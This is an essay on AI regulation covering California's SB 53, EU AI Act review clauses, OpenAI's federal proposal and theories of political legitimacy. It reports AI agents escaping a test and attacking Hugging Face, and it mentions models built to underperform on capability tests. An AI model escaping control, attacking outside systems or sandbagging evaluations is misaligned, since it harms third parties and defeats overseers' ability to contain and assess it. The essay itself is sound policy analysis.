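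The law requires the department to weigh whether the definitions are simple, whether outsiders can check them, and whether developers can tell before training if they are covered, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department must also align the definitions with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. It took public comments until 1 June 2026. In early August, the state's register of agency reports showed nothing filed (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and the first report does not appear to have come out since.

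The department was never asked to review SB 53's definition of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, and events have since exposed a weakness in it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An attack on a company's computers may injure nobody and still show that a developer cannot contain its models. The legislature had narrowed the definition shortly before passing the bill.

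The June 2024 version of SB 1047 might well have covered the attack. It would have required developers to report any case in which a model acted on its own, not at a user's request, and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. They would have had 72 hours to do so, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to convene experts to consider adding incidents like the Hugging Face attack to the definition, according to *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (Random Lengths News, 2026). He wanted the recommendations by 16 November, and they could form the basis of a special legislative session, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports. The state published them on 18 November in the announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*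 (2026). The recommendations would expand incident reporting and shorten the 15 days to 48 hours, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

California thus had a set of proposals about four months after the attack, and its planned review played no part in producing them. Whoever writes a review clause has to guess which part of the law will become outdated first. SB 53's drafters guessed that it would be the definitions of who and what the law covers. They could have avoided guessing by letting the department review every definition.

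### Reviews on a timetable

Schrepel used fourteen criteria to assess how well eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 can adapt. The laws include the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. About three quarters require somebody to collect data on the law's effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires monitoring in real time, and only for very large platforms. Most reviews come every three to five years, and the first review of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, is not due until 2030.

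In six of the eight laws, phrases such as "where appropriate" and "where necessary" make a seemingly compulsory review optional. The AI Act has some of the shortest review intervals. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and every four years whether the Act's governance works. Article 112(10) also requires it to propose amendments "if necessary" when technology changes. Schrepel, citing this article, objects that the Commission only "may" propose them. The wording is stronger than that, but his objection still holds because the Commission decides what is necessary.

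In all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision. Schrepel calls this "a single point of failure" and wants national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups to be able to trigger a review once a set threshold is met. Part of the monopoly comes from the EU's treaties, which reserve almost all legislative proposals to the Commission, so no single law could give a national regulator the power to propose amendments. A law could still let the regulator force the Commission to carry out a review and, if it decides to do nothing, publish its reasons.

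Schrepel's study covers what the laws provide for, but doesn't show whether laws with more of these features get better revisions. The July 2026 amendment is a reason to doubt that they do, because the EU revised the AI Act within two years while the mechanisms he describes were largely unused.

There is little evidence on planned revision in other fields. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen searched US environmental, health and safety regulation for programmes that both revised their rules as knowledge improved and took steps to produce that knowledge, and found few.

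Air quality standards were one of the better cases. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review them every five years, and in the late 1990s Congress paid for a large research programme on fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs. In 1997 the agency limited the yearly average of these particles to 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It lowered the limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. But the reviews often ran late. The 1997 limit came ten years after the previous revision, and only after the American Lung Association sued over the missed deadline and won.

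The deadline mattered because an outside group could ask a judge to enforce it. A judge can easily see that five years have passed. A case about whether a review was "appropriate" is much harder to win, so the phrases Schrepel found also make the reviews harder to enforce.

Compulsory reviews can also become a formality. *Reexamining Regulations* (2007), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress, of how nine US agencies reviewed their own regulations, found that reviews agencies chose to do led to further action more often than reviews the law required, most of which ended in no change. This doesn't show that required reviews are useless, because agencies are likely to choose rules they already suspect of causing trouble, while a timetable also brings up rules that work well. But an official with a deadline and little interest in the outcome can satisfy the law by writing that no change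 is needed.

### Sunset clauses and triggers

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the legislature can't keep the law by doing nothing. Supporters have to make the case for it again, ideally with evidence of what it has done. A 2026 draft of a federal AI law has such a limit, barring some state rules for only three years.

Legislatures have not always used a law's end date as a chance to learn. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an end date of December 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in September 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. Its opponents only had to avoid a vote on renewal, whereas repealing it early would have taken a majority in both houses.

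Sunset clauses therefore help whoever benefits from a deadlock. They suit experimental rules whose expiry would do little harm, such as a paperwork duty that may prove pointless. They are much riskier for rules against severe harm, because a quarrel about something else could keep a legislature from renewing them. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by making a rule continue unless somebody objects, as the EU did with the Commission's delegated powers.

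A trigger ties the change to an event instead of a date. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, states with polluted air have to prepare extra measures that take effect if an area misses its target, without a new decision by the state or the federal agency. Nobody has to guess years ahead when the measures will be needed, and officials can't avoid an unpopular decision by putting it off.

An AI law could work in a similar way. It might require a review of its thresholds within ninety days of the first time a model below the compute threshold passes a test for dangerous biological knowledge. It might also require a review after any incident in which a model escapes its developer's control. Schrepel notes that the AI Act names technological change and new risks as reasons for revision, but these have an effect only if the Commission decides to act on them.

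Measurements of AI are less dependable than measurements of air. If a legislature had passed a law in 2025 requiring a review once METR estimated that a model could handle 24-hour tasks, the review might never have been triggered, however good the models became, because METR's tests can't reliably measure tasks that long. A company might also avoid a trigger by not running the test, or by building its models to do badly on it. A trigger based on incidents depends on companies reporting them, and SB 53 defines incidents narrowly.

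The Hugging Face attack was in the news, and a governor with national ambitions responded without needing a formal trigger. Formal triggers matter more for changes that frighten nobody at the time, such as the slow fall in the computing power needed to train a dangerous model.

### What revision costs

A law that officials can revise is harder for developers to plan for. A developer may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run months before it starts. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training began, to have security measures in place and be able to shut the model down. If the state had lowered the compute threshold halfway through a run, a developer could have been in breach of duties that did not apply when the run started. The state could exempt runs already under way, but that would exempt the models that had prompted the change.

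Each revision also gives people a chance to lobby, as France and Germany did when the Commission considered changing the AI Act's threshold. Trade associations can send someone to a yearly consultation on a definition, but people who might be harmed by a model in ten years will not be there. This can lead to a threshold that rises with the market, as the one for supercomputers did. Fixed laws attract lobbying too, as Colorado's did, but their opponents have to win a vote in public.

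A law that is revised often may also lose some of its defenders, because people are less likely to make plans that depend on it if it could change next January.

Delegation also moves decisions from elected legislators to people whom voters can't remove. The Frontier Model Division would have worked under a board of five appointees, one of them from the AI industry. The technical knowledge that makes such people useful may give them an interest in the result. A legislature can require them to publish reasons, and it can keep the power to overrule them, as the EU's lawmakers did. Delegation gets harder to justify as the details become more important. Even a change that looks technical, such as lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, can decide whether a company faces any duties at all.

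### A model that keeps learning

Developers usually train a model, test it and release it, and the released version stays the same until they replace it. If a developer instead released a model that kept learning from its work, customers in June would be using a different model from the one the developer tested in January. Most current clauses assume that models do not change in this way after release.

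SB 53 counts the computing used in a model's original training and in any later fine-tuning or other material modification toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A model that began with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and added 5 × 10^24 a month would reach the threshold after eight months, while already in use. The developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. If the model changes a little every day, each change may be too small to require a report. The law leaves large developers to describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial.

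If a model never stops learning, it will eventually pass any compute figure the law sets, so an official who could only adjust that figure would be of little help. An official with the power to replace the measure might instead require monthly tests of what the model can do, however much computing it had used. A yearly review would be much too slow for monitoring the model, but it might be fast enough for updating the law, since whether "training" is still a useful word does not change from week to week.

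SB 1047's ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk would have worked better than a compute threshold for models that keep changing after training. The ban covered using a model and making it available, so a developer whose model became dangerous after release would have had to stop offering it. Developers would also have had to certify their compliance every year while the model was in use. Yearly certification is infrequent for a model that changes daily, but the duty did not depend on when training ended.

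The AI Act has a clause for systems that keep learning after they are sold. The provider of a high-risk system must assess it, or have it assessed, before selling it and again after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes from learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them and documented them in the first assessment. This could work for hiring software that adjusts how much weight it gives to experience, within limits set in advance. It works far less well for a general-purpose model that learns from millions of different tasks, because its provider can't list beforehand what it will learn to do.

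## What can a proposal about what should be done establish?

Schrepel wants more bodies to be able to start a review of an EU law, Ord suggests a second compute threshold, and Dickinson wants legislatures to hold back. These proposals are normative, meaning they say what should be done rather than describe how things are or predict how they will turn out. Research on old statutes and new models can make such a proposal more or less convincing, but it cannot by itself settle whether to adopt it.

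### What a proposal needs

One proposal is that the US government should require tests of the most capable models before release, to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Its supporters probably think that preventing a mass-casualty attack is worth some delay and expense, which is a value judgement. Their case also depends on a forecast that models will soon be able to give such help, if they can't already, and on a causal claim that testing would make an attack less likely, for instance because developers would fix the weaknesses it found. Some agency has to be able and willing to run the tests. That agency or Congress also needs the right to impose them on people who object, though philosophers disagree about where such a right comes from.

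If one of these premises is false, the argument fails. For example, testing American models would achieve little if attackers could download equally capable models from abroad. The proposal might still be right for some other reason.

People easily overestimate a proposal whose steps all look likely. Suppose the forecast, the causal claim and the claim about the agency each have an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. That may still be enough to justify a cheap measure against a terrible harm, but deciding whether it is enough requires another value judgement.

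The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take his point to be that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. "This model can help someone make a virus, and a test would reveal it" does not entail "we ought to test it" until someone adds that we ought to prevent such help. People rarely state that premise because hardly anyone disagrees with it, but it matters when preventing such help means giving up something else that people value.

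Imagine two senators who agree that testing would delay each new model by three months and cut the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. They also agree on how many patients would wait longer for medicines the models help discover. One votes for the tests because she thinks a government's first duty is to protect people from attack. The other votes against them because he counts a death from late treatment the same as a death from an attack, and expects late treatment to cause more deaths. More research on biological weapons would not settle their disagreement.

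Evidence can still refute an argument more easily than it can prove one. A study showing that the tests miss most dangerous models would remove the reason for requiring them, whatever one's values, but people could accept a study showing that the tests work and still disagree about whether they are worth the delay.

### The best rule and the best available rule

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished ideal theory, which works out principles for a society where everyone complies with them, from non-ideal theory, which deals with what to do when some people don't. Stopping training on dangerous models until they are safe might be the best rule if every developer would obey it, but if only careful developers would, it could let careless ones take the lead. This was part of Karnofsky's case against Anthropic pausing alone. An argument for a worldwide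 pause therefore doesn't by itself show that one company or country should pause.

Getting as close as possible to the ideal is not always best either. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when one condition for the best outcome is not met, meeting all the others can make things worse.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can choose between real options without first describing a perfect one, much as we can compare two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. A theory of the perfect AI law may not help a legislator decide which of two imperfect bills is better.

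A. John Simmons, a political philosopher, replied in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that the higher of two nearby peaks can be the wrong one to climb if it leads away from the highest. This is a reasonable worry about AI law. A weak federal statute might be better than none today, but if it displaced stronger state laws and Congress then lost interest, it could prevent something better. Comparing real options has to include what each makes easier or harder later.

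### Real regulators and perfect ones

Harold Demsetz, an American economist, criticised a related mistake in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms invest too little in invention, and that government could make up the shortfall. Demsetz objected to concluding that the government should step in because a real market falls short of an ideal outcome. He called this the "nirvana" approach. He thought the market should be compared with government as it would actually act, with its own errors and interests.

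Dickinson makes the same objection to AI statutes. Legislatures are slow and respond to organised interests, so he expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. That is a good reason not to assume a statute will work as its sponsors hope.

Comparing a real regulator with a perfect market or perfect courts would be just as mistaken. Dickinson comes close to doing this when he describes general legal principles as ready for whatever the future holds. Courts can be slow too. They disagreed for decades over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a fair comparison would be between slow legislatures and slow courts.

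Claims about the danger need the same care. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that, within an hour, students without scientific training had got chatbots to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports finding substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If the information is that easy to find, a rule on language models may prevent less harm than tighter control of the laboratories that make genetic material to order. This was a fair point about the chatbots of 2023, but each new generation of models needs a new comparison. OpenAI's warning about novices in April 2025 suggests that the result may already have changed.

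### Goals that get in each other's way

Even a rule that achieves its own goal can obstruct another goal. To find out whether a benefits programme treats racial groups differently, an agency has to know people's race, but the US Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to limit the personal data they collect. Guha and colleagues recount that when a president ordered agencies to look for such disparities, 21 of 25 reported problems with data.

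Hiring software raises a similar difficulty. The federal employment regulator advises that selecting people from a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate is a sign of discrimination. Companies often try to meet this figure by discarding any information that correlates closely with race or sex, which may include the best predictor of how well someone would do the job.

A proposal for AI that is safe, private, fair and explainable can attract wide support because it leaves open which goal should give way when these goals conflict. Legislators have to make that choice when they write detailed legal text, and some supporters may then withdraw their support. Guha and colleagues warn that if Congress enacts only general principles, companies and officials will make the choice instead.

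### Can anyone carry it out?

Guha and colleagues examined four common proposals for regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. They considered whether the necessary technology exists and whether the US government could run each scheme, but mostly did not consider whether Congress would pass it.

Disclosure, which makes developers publish information, is the easiest to start because the companies do most of the work. But some of the information may not exist. Researchers have no agreed way to explain why a large model gave a particular answer, and developers cannot reliably predict what harm a new system will do. Disclosure also needs people who will check the information and act on it. In financial markets, analysts study what companies publish and shareholders can sue over false statements, but it is less clear who would do either for AI.

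Registration gives the information to the government, which has to decide which systems must be registered. A model that falls below the threshold on release may exceed it once someone connects it to other software. Registration also needs enforcement. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, and those who don't can be fined thousands of dollars a day. In one sample, almost 55% of trials broke the reporting rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone.

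Under licensing, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model, so officials would have to define in advance what is safe enough. This is hard for a general-purpose model because nobody knows all its uses, whereas a car's crash test can imitate common accidents. Officials would also have to decide which of a model's frequent updates needed a new licence. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, so licensing can work for products with a narrow purpose. Guha and colleagues worry that licensing general-purpose models would favour large companies that can afford the process.

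Audits need agreed standards and auditors who are independent of the companies that pay them. New York City required bias audits of hiring software and then delayed enforcement twice, partly because so many people asked what the audits had to contain. Standards can take decades. Federal researchers began working on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, the first standard for it came out in 1986, and the government started taking all ten fingerprints at visa offices and airports only in 2008.

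All four schemes need experts, but fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into government. Guha and colleagues conclude that the government should start by having developers report harmful incidents, and should supervise private auditors much as it supervises accountants. They advise against a new agency for all AI, because at least eight agencies already regulate it in their own fields.

These difficulties show what a proposal has left out, but the proposal may still be better than doing nothing. Some of them shrink if the law covers only a few developers. For example, registering the handful of companies that California's law covers would be far easier than registering the more than 120,000 models that Hugging Face hosted when Guha and colleagues wrote.

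### OpenAI's plan for Congress

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) is a detailed proposal for a federal law. It starts from the value judgement that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should decide the rules for frontier AI and influence how fast it develops. OpenAI already sees early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Its main forecast is that this will create problems that existing institutions cannot handle.

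Much of the plan depends on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department that tests models by agreement with their developers. The right-hand column below lists premises the recommendations need, whether or not OpenAI states them.

| Recommendation | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Developers assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, secure unreleased models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers | Developers can find the main dangers, and someone acts on the reports |
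| Large developers undergo a yearly outside audit | Common standards and enough independent auditors exist |
| Developers face penalties for breaches and get no blanket protection from liability | Regulators and courts can detect breaches and trace harm to a model |
| The federal law displaces state laws on the same risks | The leading states agree on the essentials, and Congress will keep its law up to date |
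| CAISI becomes permanent, with more money, experts and access to classified computers | Congress will pay, and specialists will work for the government |
| Once CAISI is ready, it tests the most capable models before public release | Tests find dangers in time, and developers follow advice they are free to ignore |
| Assessors certified by CAISI regularly check security, internal use of models and progress towards self-improvement | Someone can measure that progress |
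| Federal agencies stop using untested frontier models | The tests are a good guide to safety in government work |
| Developers share safety information, and democracies coordinate | Companies would not use this freedom to limit competition |
| The government tightens chip export controls and invests in computing and defences | An American lead makes AI safer, and defenders can improve faster than attackers |

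The value judgement would support a stronger plan than this one. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. So a private company would still decide whether to release a model that federal experts considered dangerous. OpenAI could reply that the decision would be indirectly democratic, because Congress would have chosen to leave it to developers. That reply is consistent, but it uses "democratic" in a weaker sense than a reader might expect.

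OpenAI also relies on an "emerging consensus" among California, New York and Illinois. Three states are a small sample, and their consensus partly reflects which provisions survived negotiation. California's legislators, for instance, dropped the audits that OpenAI now wants Congress to require.

### Three changes of circumstance

If AI progresses much more slowly than OpenAI expects, protecting whistleblowers and securing unreleased models would still make sense, because some dangers exist already. Mandatory testing would become more practical, because CAISI would have time to hire people and learn from mistakes. But the case for displacing state laws would be weaker, because there would be less reason to cut short the policy experiments for which OpenAI praises the states.

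If progress is much faster, the plan's caution becomes its main weakness. OpenAI wants to build CAISI up gradually and require testing only when CAISI is ready. Suppose CAISI can run four evaluations at a time and each takes three months, which makes sixteen a year. It could test every qualifying model if developers released twelve a year, but if they released forty, twenty-four might go out without a completed test. A yearly audit would also come too late for a model that its developer had already replaced.

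Faster progress may also create more of the danger inside the companies, where a model could help build its successor before the public sees either. OpenAI partly allows for this by asking assessors to examine internal use. But the plan's duty to report incidents concerns "deployed models", and it is unclear whether that would include an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test six weeks after the plan came out.

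The remaining case is a government with other priorities, and there is a recent example. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that lets developers voluntarily share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation, the order cannot be read to authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release, and Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. Congress could still require testing by statute, but CAISI would remain part of the executive branch, and a president who disliked the work could leave it short of staff.

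An understaffed CAISI would miss its deadlines, and OpenAI's deadline clause would then unintentionally let developers release their models anyway, with the state laws already gone. OpenAI wants the federal framework "in place" before state laws are displaced, but a framework can be enacted long before anyone has tested a model under it. Congress could reduce this risk by displacing state laws only after CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations on time.

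### Does it matter who proposes it?

OpenAI would benefit from parts of its plan. One federal law is cheaper to follow than several state laws, and an agency without the power to block releases cannot disrupt the company's schedule. Other parts, such as the audits and the lack of blanket protection from lawsuits, would cost it money.

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency that would license advanced AI (Stanford HAI, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, 2023). Three years later OpenAI opposed giving CAISI the power to approve or block releases. A critic could attribute both positions to self-interest, since licensing keeps out smaller rivals but could also delay OpenAI's own products. Because self-interest could explain either position equally well, it is little help in judging whether either is right.

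A proposer's stake in the outcome is still a good guide to which premises need checking. Much of the plan's urgency depends on a claim about how far OpenAI's models are speeding up its own research, which outsiders cannot easily check, whereas anyone can read three state laws and judge how much they agree.

### How much depends on the forecast

Forecasters disagree widely about when far more capable AI will arrive. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the median expert's date as 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. For superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, the median was 2047.

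Other forecasts are much earlier. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032, according to the site's list of AGI questions. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

These forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. An AI could design its successor and still be worse at law than a good lawyer. Recent test results have also led the Forecasting Research Institute to suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But defining the events in the same way and correcting the estimates would probably not remove all the disagreement.

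Suppose CAISI would be ready for compulsory testing in 2030. If Clark is right, CAISI will probably be too late for the event OpenAI most wants it to watch. If the median expert is right, it will have about twenty years of practice before AGI arrives. Two people could therefore share OpenAI's values and its view of how testing works, and still disagree about whether to build CAISI gradually or quickly. They would have less reason to disagree about protecting whistleblowers, which is worth doing on either timetable.

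### Proposals that begin with "if"

People who disagree about when AI will gain a capability can sometimes agree on a conditional commitment of the form "if a model can do X, then its developer must do Y". Someone who expects X in 2028 gets a safeguard in time, and someone who expects it in 2050 accepts a duty that should be almost no burden for decades.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way. As Guha and colleagues describe it, the company promised not to release models that showed potential for catastrophic misuse, and compared this to safety testing of cars and aircraft before sale. A developer can make such a promise without forecasting when the danger will come, but keeping it requires a test that can show whether the danger has come and a willingness to act even when acting is expensive. Anthropic later found that its tests could not show this conclusively,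 and withdrew its pledge to pause.

OpenAI's plan contains a looser condition. Compulsory testing would begin "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", but OpenAI does not propose who would decide when CAISI had reached that point. An opponent could claim every year that CAISI was not yet ready. Testing would be harder to put off if it depended on a condition that officials can check, such as ten voluntary evaluations completed on time.

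This kind of criticism is possible only because OpenAI wrote its conditions down. A general call for responsible AI would be too vague to criticize in this way. Legislators can also use material from a detailed proposal, even if they disagree with its author.

### From the California report to SB 53

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues declined to support or oppose any particular bill. They instead offered eight principles, the first of which was to balance the technology's benefits against its material risks. That principle leaves others to decide how much weight to give each, and Californians were divided about generative AI. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 of them, 48% were worried or pessimistic about it and 38% were optimistic or excited.

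The final report came out in June 2025, when SB 53 was already before the legislature. At first, the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and set out plans for a public computing centre. In July its author, Senator Scott Wiener, added duties to publish safety information and report incidents, in line with the report.

| The report's principles | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Openness about safety practices and testing before release | Large developers publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments |
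| Openness about how developers acquire data and how their models affect society | No general duty to publish either |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protects employees whose work involves the most serious safety risks |
| Outside evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, who get no special legal protection |
| Reporting of harmful events after release | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office |
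| Thresholds that can change, including what they measure | A state department recommends changes to the legislature |

The overlap does not prove that the report caused these provisions, some of which were already common practice. But Newsom had commissioned the report, so a bill that followed its principles was harder for him to veto.

The report had less influence where its principles would have given outsiders more power over developers. It supported outside evaluation, but the final version of SB 53 did not require audits. Illinois enacted an audit requirement a month after OpenAI had asked Congress for a national one.

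## What would give anyone the right to decide about frontier AI?

A law that requires tests of frontier models binds developers who would rather not do the testing. It also affects patients and businesses that had no part in the decision if it delays a useful model, and it may affect many more people if it lets a dangerous one through. OpenAI's plan for Congress starts from the view that democratic governments should make such laws. Many people would agree, but for different reasons, and those reasons determine the limits of a government's right to decide and who else might share it.

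### Power, authority and belief

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Influencing bail decisions in many places at once used to require going through legislatures or courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can do it by telling engineers to apply a different idea of fairness. A company that decides what its model will refuse to do has a similar power over the model's users.

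Authority is the right to rule. An armed robber has power over the people he threatens, but no right to their money. Governments are harder to classify, because a general who seizes power may claim the right to rule, and most people may go along with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls this effective, or "de facto", authority. A legitimate authority actually has the right it claims.

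In the descriptive sense used by the German sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its right to rule, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. A survey can measure that belief, but people can be wrong about their rulers, so it can't establish that a regime is legitimate in the normative sense of actually having the right to rule.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the descriptive sense of legitimacy. He argues that voluntary compliance and lasting policy depend on people recognising a decision-maker's right to decide, however well it performs. Social media, for example, let far more people publish and organise, yet the public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. If he is right, even a well-designed AI rule may not last when people distrust the body that made it. But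 trust doesn't give anyone the right to decide, since a company could win it with a clever advertising campaign. The accounts below concern what would give a decision-maker that right.

### Consent

The English philosopher John Locke argued in 1690 that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody comes under another's political power without agreeing to it. Consent explains how one person could gain a right to command an equal.

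But hardly anyone has agreed to be governed. Locke answered that people can consent tacitly, for instance by living in a country. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's rule by staying, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, adds that agreeing to obey a wicked ruler creates no duty to obey, just as promising to do something atrocious creates no duty to do it.

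Consent is even less help with frontier AI. A customer who accepts a developer's terms agrees to terms for her own use of the model. Her neighbour has agreed to nothing, but he could still die in an epidemic that someone started with the model's help. Requiring everyone's consent would let one objector stop all developers if building AI needed permission, or one developer stop every law if restricting AI did. Somebody would first have to decide which of the two needs permission, and unanimous consent can't settle that either.

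### An equal say

Citizens of a democracy do not agree to every law, but each has a say in who makes the laws. Hershovitz gives several reasons why this might matter apart from the quality of the decisions. Government shapes people's lives so deeply that excluding them from it takes away some of their control over their own lives. Moral experts are also much harder to identify than medical experts, so nobody can easily claim the right to settle moral questions for everyone. On this view, a law binds citizens because they made it together, much as a football team can bind its members by deciding which tournament to enter.

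Hershovitz calls the main difficulty "the problem of losers". If 51% of voters want a pause in AI development and 49% don't, it is not obvious that the 49% have bound themselves to the result. One answer is that letting the 49% decide would give them more than an equal say. This works for a single vote, but it is less convincing when a minority loses every time or loses its basic rights. That is why most democracies protect some rights from ordinary majorities.

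People can have an equal say in choosing a government without taking part in each of its decisions. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that involving more people in more decisions about AI would duplicate the work of existing institutions. It would also demand time and money that people have in unequal amounts, and participants might overlook moral problems they themselves create. He would rather make the public agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic. He also denies that AI creates a need for legitimacy that wider participation would meet. That is easy to accept for a program that recommends films, but less so for releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the release imposes a risk on people who cannot refuse it. His other objections still apply to such a release, and they suggest that voters can authorise a regulator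 without making its decisions themselves.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is normally legitimate for you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following its orders than by deciding for yourself.

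Hershovitz explains this with the example of Andy, a patient who knows nothing about medicine and will probably choose a better drug by following his doctor's orders. Dave, who is a doctor, has no such reason to obey his mother, who likes folk remedies. So someone may have authority over one person but not another. An authority also doesn't have to be an expert. Drivers do better when somebody decides which side of the road they all use, even if that person knows nothing about cars.

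*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out two further conditions. The authority must base its orders on reasons that apply to the people it commands, and getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. For example, a matchmaker couldn't order you to marry someone, even if she could choose you a better husband than you could.

Raz's account supports regulating developers even when they know more about their models than any official does. If rival companies would each stop training a dangerous model only when the others did too, an agency that makes them all stop helps each company do what it already had reason to do, as a traffic rule does for drivers.

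The strongest objection is that government differs from medicine. Hershovitz points out that we mind when a government makes a good decision behind closed doors, though we don't mind how a doctor reached good advice. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that sound decisions cannot fully explain a democracy's authority. Raz could answer that people have reason to want a say, but then authority would depend on more than the quality of the orders.

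A second difficulty is whether people must be able to tell that an authority serves them. Kirby quotes Raz's 2006 claim that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", but finds that other parts of Raz's work support the opposite view. If the requirement holds, it is a serious obstacle for anyone whose evidence is secret. A developer might be the best judge of its own models, but outsiders could not tell it apart from one that only claimed to be.

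### Good results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Decisions have input legitimacy when they reflect what citizens want, and output legitimacy when they solve citizens' common problems. Output legitimacy matters because people in an epidemic gain little from a government that consults everyone and then fails to distribute the vaccine.

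Good results can give a regulator legitimacy only if people agree on what counts as success. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites Scharpf's view that the EU relies almost entirely on this "output legitimacy", and notes that it becomes fragile once people dispute the results. A regulator also needs the right to act before there are any results to judge. With frontier AI, success might mean that no disaster happened, and after several years without one, people still couldn't tell whether the regulator was good or lucky.

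Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply this criticism to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They argue that writers on AI governance concentrate on achieving good outcomes and neglect how decisions are made. They conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks legitimacy. That conclusion depends on their assumption that legitimacy requires some minimum of democracy. Someone who judges governments purely by results would reject that assumption.

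### Knowing better and being in charge

Decisions about frontier models depend on technical facts that few people understand, and a mistake could kill many people. But in *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund argues that expertise alone doesn't give anyone political authority. He accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that they should therefore be in charge. A neighbour who knows more about nutrition than you do can't order you to eat spinach, and political experts likewise need some further reason why they may give orders.

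In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but not to let its score determine the sentence. Rost observes that predicting reoffending better than judges would not give a program the right to decide who goes to prison. COMPAS's expertise was also doubtful, since later research found that it did no better than untrained volunteers.

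Expertise about AI also covers only part of the decision. The two senators who disagreed about delaying medicines to prevent an attack had the same facts. A computer scientist could have told them more about the tests, but would have had no special knowledge of how to weigh one death against another.

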